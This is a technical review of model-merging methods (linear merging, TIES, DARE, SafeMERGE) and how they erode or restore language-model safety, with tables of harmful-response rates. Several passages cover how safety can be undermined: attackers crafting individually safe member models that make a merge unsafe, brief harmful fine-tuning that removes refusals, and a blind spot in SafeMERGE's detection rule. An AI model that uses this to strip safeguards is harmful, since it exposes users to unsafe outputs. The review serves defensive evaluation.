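Linear merging applies the formula unmodified, so changes with opposite signs partly cancel. Yadav and colleagues designed TIES (2023) to avoid this. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) summarises the method as trimming the smallest changes and then settling disagreements about sign. For each weight, TIES adds up the remaining changes, takes the sign of the total, and averages only the changes with that sign.

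The table works through three weights. It assumes that TIES trims changes smaller than 0.1 and adds its result at full strength.

| Weight | Change from skill training | Change from safety training | Linear, half of each | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 2 | −0.60 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| 3 | +0.02 | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.30 |

On the second weight, the skill change is larger, so TIES keeps all of it and discards the safety change. If refusals depend on that weight, TIES damages them more than linear merging does. On the third weight, TIES keeps the whole safety change, while linear merging roughly halves it. TIES selects changes by size, which may have little to do with how much they matter for refusing harmful requests.

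DARE, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2024, thins out each task vector at random before combining them. It sets each change to zero with probability $p$ and divides the rest by $1-p$. A change $\tau$ therefore keeps its average value:

$$p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot\frac{\tau}{1-p} = \tau$$

With $p = 0.9$, one change in ten is kept and multiplied by ten. The resulting error in each weight has a standard deviation of three times the original change. But a neuron adds up signals from thousands of weights, so these errors can largely cancel if the original changes are small. Developers then combine the thinned vectors by linear merging or TIES.

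### A procedure for merging and testing

1. Confirm that all members come from the same base checkpoint.
2. Subtract the base weights from each member to get its task vector.
3. Choose a merging rule, and include linear merging as a comparison.
4. Build merges at several values of each coefficient, including the values that give back each member alone.
5. Test capability and safety separately at every point.
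6. Choose the coefficients on one set of prompts and confirm the choice on another.

Matching file layouts aren't enough for the first step. Two separate pretraining runs of the same architecture produce weight matrices of identical size, so subtracting one model's weights from the other's raises no error, but the result is meaningless. Comparing the weights usually exposes the mistake, because a fine-tuned model's weights tend to stay close to those of its base, while the large weight matrices of separate runs are mostly unrelated entry by entry.

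The safety tests in the fifth step should include plain harmful requests, jailbreak prompts and harmless requests that sound dangerous. A merged model can refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and *Safety Patching* found that existing merging methods, applied directly, did not resolve the conflict between safety and refusing too much. Averaging capability and safety into one score can hide a serious loss, since a gain of ten points in mathematics would offset a loss of ten points in refusing harmful requests. A better method is to set a minimum safety score, then choose the most capable merge that meets it.

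### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safety training. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass of fine-tuning on a set of ordinary instructions.

In December 2024, Farn and colleagues proposed merging the models from before and after fine-tuning. If the safety-aligned model from before is the base, this simply shrinks the fine-tuning change:

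$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + w\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{aligned}}), \qquad 0 < w < 1$$

Merging helps if safety returns faster than the new skill fades as $w$ falls. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) uses a related method, interpolating between a specialist model's vector and a general assistant's. It reports safer specialists with no loss of usefulness in their field.

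*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) merged a separate safe model into the fine-tuned model only where the task training seemed to have damaged safety. The safe model had been fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with safe responses. The paper tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each fine-tuned on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) or biomedical questions (PubMedQA). The table gives the results for mathematics. "Harmful" is the percentage of responses to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, that a labelling model flagged as unsafe.

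| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, before-and-after merge | Harmful, SafeMERGE | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, before-and-after merge | Accuracy, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 72.9 |
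| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 65.7 | 78.4 |

Across the eight combinations of model and task, the average share of harmful responses was 23.2% after fine-tuning, 14.1% after merging with the earlier model and 8.9% with SafeMERGE. The comparison favours SafeMERGE somewhat, because its safe model had extra safety training. Adding safety examples to the original fine-tuning data also worked well, with an average of 12.0%. SafeMERGE wasn't always the safest method. For Llama-2 on biomedical questions, subtracting a task vector learned from harmful training left 5.8% of responses harmful, compared with 8.1% for SafeMERGE, but its accuracy was 57.1%, compared with SafeMERGE's 72.2%.

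Djuhera and colleagues, like earlier researchers, tuned their settings on the same prompts they used for testing. For one of the eight combinations, they also tuned on a fifth of the data and tested on the rest, and the results were similar.

### How SafeMERGE chooses layers

SafeMERGE works with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that learns a small update $\Delta W_f$ for selected tables of weights and leaves the original weights alone. For each such layer, the method takes the difference between the chat model and its base as a guide to where safety training changed the weights:

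$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad C = \frac{V V^\top}{\|V\|}, \qquad \rho = \cos\big(\Delta W_f,\; C\,\Delta W_f\big)$$

If $\rho$ is high, the task update lies mostly in the directions that alignment used. If it falls below a threshold of about 0.7, the method mixes in the safe model's update $\Delta W_s$, typically with a share of 20% to 30%:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$$

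This changed 28 of Llama-2's 64 LoRA layers and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. Changing as few as eight layers lowered harmfulness substantially.

Djuhera and colleagues say the rule catches updates that are at right angles to the safety direction or opposed to it, but replacing $\Delta W_f$ with $-\Delta W_f$ leaves $\rho$ unchanged because the two minus signs cancel in the cosine. If $V$ had only one direction, an update that exactly reversed the safety training would score 1, the same as one that reinforced it. The method worked on ordinary task training, which may rarely produce such a reversal, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a layer is safe.

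### Where TIES did worse

Linear merging and DARE gave similar results within SafeMERGE, but TIES was less reliable, as the next table shows. The table lists the rate of harmful responses on DirectHarm and accuracy on the task, both in per cent.

| Model and task | Harmful, linear | Harmful, TIES | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, mathematics | 7.5 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 26.5 |
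| Llama-2, biomedical | 8.1 | 4.3 | 72.2 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3.1, mathematics | 8.8 | 12.9 | 78.5 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1, biomedical | 9.1 | 13.8 | 79.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen-2, mathematics | 8.2 | 15.8 | 72.9 | 60.7 |
| Qwen-2, biomedical | 8.5 | 18.5 | 80.3 | 75.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, mathematics | 10.1 | 15.5 | 78.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen-2.5, biomedical | 11.1 | 14.4 | 79.5 | 75.1 |

TIES produced more harmful responses than linear merging in six of the eight cases, and it was less accurate in all eight. Every TIES merge was still safer than the fine-tuned model it was meant to repair. In most cases both scores were close to those of the original chat model, as if the merge had lost much of both the task training and the extra safety training. Trimming and sign conflicts could cause that, but Djuhera and colleagues do not establish the cause.

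### When a member makes the merge less safe

*When Skills Meet Safety* credits Hammoud and colleagues' 2024 paper, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", with showing that naively merging skill models into a safety-aligned model weakens its safety, and cites later studies that found sharp rises in harmful responses in the worst cases. As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues used safety data when setting the merging coefficients. The subject a model was fine-tuned on is a poor guide to the risk of merging it, since fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad advice can cause broad misbehaviour.

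*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) points out that a merged model may also answer harmful requests that each of its members would refuse. This can happen if the weights that make the members refuse cancel when averaged, like the query and key weights in the earlier attention example. Attackers can prepare members that behave safely on their own but make the merged model unsafe, so testing every member separately is not enough to show that the merge is safe.

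### Is a merge at least as safe as its base model?

Developers sometimes merge a chat model with its base model to recover something that post-training damaged. Hu and colleagues did this to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They mainly used SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but straight-line merging gave similar capability scores.

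Merging the base and chat versions of Gemma-3-12B produced a model that outscored both on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The base model scored 42.4% and the chat model 39.8%, while a merge with $\lambda = 0.4$, where 0 is the base and 1 the chat model, scored 44.3%. The merge also had a lower calibration error than the chat model, 0.22 compared with 0.53.

Safety followed a different pattern. The table compares capability with scores on ToxiGen, a hate speech test where higher scores are safer. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

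| λ | Gemma-3-12B: ToxiGen | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B: ToxiGen | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 42.4 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 43.6 | 29.4 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 40.7 | 57.8 | 45.1 | 44.9 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 43.2 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 45.8 | 55.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 41.4 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 45.0 | 56.8 |
| 1 (chat) | 86.4 | 39.8 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 43.1 | 71.4 |

At $\lambda = 0.9$, the Gemma merge kept 98% of the chat model's gain in following instructions but only 35% of its gain on ToxiGen. The Qwen merge lost all of the ToxiGen gain. Choosing $\lambda = 0.4$ for Gemma based on its knowledge score and calibration would have produced a model no better than the base on ToxiGen.

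Hu and colleagues argue that any merge between the public base model and the chat model is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", but their own results don't support this. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below their base on ToxiGen, where higher is safer, and all nine Gemma merges scored 1.0 to 2.6 points above their base on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge where lower is safer. This is weak evidence that the merges are more dangerous, because the differences are small and reported without error margins, and nine neighbouring merges are not nine independent tests. But the arithmetic of merging doesn't guarantee that a merge is at least as safe as the base either, because a merged model can score worse than both of the models it combines, just as loss on the path between two networks can rise above its value at both endpoints.

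The comparison also leaves out how useful a model is to someone who wants to misuse it. The base Gemma model followed only 19% of the instructions in the test, while the merge at 0.9 followed 76%. If two models know the same dangerous facts and neither refuses, the one that follows instructions better gives more practical help. Hu and colleagues reasonably point out that people can already fine-tune a public base model themselves, so a merge may add little new risk. That doesn't make the merge a safe replacement for the chat model, and they too call for thorough safety tests before anyone uses one. Those tests would need to measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, which ToxiGen and WMDP don't do.

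### Leaving the region where a model refuses

Chen and colleagues studied how safety can fail while other abilities survive. They moved the weights of single chat models in different directions and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests along the way. They use "basin" to mean a region around a single model where a score stays nearly constant, which differs from the basins described so far.

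The first directions were random. The researchers added noise to all the weights at once:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\delta$$

where every entry of $\delta$ is an independent random number with a standard deviation of 1. Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score up to $\alpha = 0.001$, and its scores of 84% in mathematics and 76% in general knowledge stayed the same up to 0.0015. Coding began at 88%, was down to 74% at 0.004 and reached zero at 0.006. Different random directions gave nearly identical curves, and larger models had wider plateaus. The plateau of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight version.

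Plateaus for different abilities can differ in width. In the Llama and Qwen models, the safety plateau was about as wide as the one for general ability, but in a Mistral model it was much narrower. A random change of the right size could therefore move the Mistral model off its safety plateau without harming its general ability.

Chen and colleagues then used gradients to search for the most damaging direction of the same length. Every ability collapsed at the smallest step they plotted along that direction. A model can therefore be very robust to random changes but fragile in particular directions.

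Fine-tuning directions fell in between. The researchers followed three of them from Qwen2.5-7B:

- The direction toward the developer's own version for long documents behaved much like a random one.
- The direction learned from one pass through a set of ordinary instructions had a narrower plateau with steeper sides.
- The direction learned from ten steps of training on harmful answers destroyed safety almost at once, while knowledge, mathematics and coding remained intact.

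The model trained on harmful answers had quickly learned to begin its replies with words of agreement. Chen and colleagues describe such training as moving in nearly the worst direction. The results support this for refusals, but the training did little harm to anything else, so an ordinary capability test would have missed the change.

Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee from the width of a plateau. Suppose a model's average safety score is $p$ when its weights carry random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If fine-tuning then moves the weights a distance $\|\Delta\|$, the average score of the noisy model is still at least

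$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they use $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.003$. The guaranteed score is down to 50% once $\|\Delta\|$ reaches $1.28 \times 0.003$, or about 0.004. For comparison, noise of that size on 7 billion weights moves the model a distance of about $0.003\sqrt{7\times10^9} \approx 250$, some 65,000 times as far. Even a single first step of Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001 would move all those weights a distance of about 0.8. The guarantee is valid in every direction, including the worst, and for that reason it is far too loose to vouch for a real fine-tune or merge.

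Widening the plateau may still help in practice. When Chen and colleagues pretrained a small GPT-2 model (127 million weights) with noise added to its weights, it lost less of its earlier ability in later fine-tuning. They tested forgetting in general, not merging.

The width of a model's plateau under random noise is a poor guide to how far a developer can safely move the model along a particular task vector, because task vectors are fine-tuning directions rather than random ones. The developer can find where the model's refusals start to fail only by running safety tests at several points along that vector.

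### Why a low loss barrier doesn't certify a merge

Ordinary loss is an average over a great deal of text, most of which has nothing to do with refusing. Even on harmful requests, the part of a reply that decides between refusal and compliance can be very short. Suppose the first word decides, and merging lowers the probability of the refusing word from 0.6 to 0.4 while a word of agreement takes the rest. A model that always picks the likelier word now complies. The loss on that word rises by

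$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41 \text{ nats}$$

If the reference refusal is 200 tokens long and nothing else changes, its average loss rises by only 0.002 nats. On encyclopedia articles or mathematics problems, the loss might not change at all. A barrier measured on such text can be close to zero even when the merged model has stopped refusing.

Hu and colleagues' sweep shows a milder version of this with real models. On MMLU-Pro, the Gemma merges scored above the straight line between the base and the chat model, so there was no barrier in accuracy. The weighted baseline for ToxiGen at $\lambda = 0.9$ is

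$$0.1 \times 43.2 + 0.9 \times 86.4 = 82.1$$

and the merge scored 58.2, a shortfall of 23.9 points. For Qwen the shortfall at the same place was 22.4 points. The same path can be level for one kind of behaviour and have a deep dip for another. Hu and colleagues explain the success of their merges by linear mode connectivity, but that explanation covers the capability results and not the loss of safety.

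Whether a path has a barrier also depends on the baseline. Song and Zheng define the barrier as the rise above the worse endpoint, not above the average of the two. By that definition, the Gemma path has no barrier even on ToxiGen, because no merge scored below the base model. The claim about a safety floor rests on the same comparison and has the same defect. If one endpoint has little or no safety training, a merge can lose everything that safety training added and still match the worse endpoint.

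Developers can apply the barrier formula to the share of harmful requests a model answers, which is more useful than a barrier on ordinary loss. This measure still averages over prompts, so they should also compare the non-refusal profiles of the merge and its safest member. A high barrier on ordinary loss is still a good reason to reject a merge early, since it usually means the merged model has lost general ability.

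### Merging models from separate pretraining runs

Hu and colleagues and Djuhera and colleagues merged models that share a base, so their experiments provide no direct evidence about safety when the merged models come from separate pretraining runs. Song and Zheng call shared pretrained weights the most important condition for language models to be linearly connected. Without shared weights, a developer would first have to match the models, and even matched language models have lost a large part of their ability at the midpoint. Such a weak model might get good refusal scores only because it can't answer harmful requests, so those scores would be poor evidence of safety.

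Learned matching adds a safety risk if its tuning text contains no refusals, because the search then does not reward a merged model for refusing harmful requests. Including refusals might help, but the safety test would then need different prompts and styles of attack. Otherwise, it would measure only how well the search had fitted its examples.

There is also the question of moving safety training alone. Hu and colleagues describe a method by Cao and colleagues that adds a chat model's task vector to a newer version of its base. If the developer made the newer version by continuing to train the old one, the two probably still use their weights in similar ways. If it comes from a new pretraining run, the vector would change weights that now play other roles. For two networks whose weights differ by a reordering or rotation $R$, the vector would have to undergo the same change, because

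$$R(\theta_0 + \tau) = R(\theta_0) + R(\tau)$$

If the match were exact, adding $R(\tau)$ to the new base would transfer the safety behaviour completely. Real runs match only approximately, so the new model may have safety gaps that the original chat model didn't have, and the original's safety results can't replace testing the new one.
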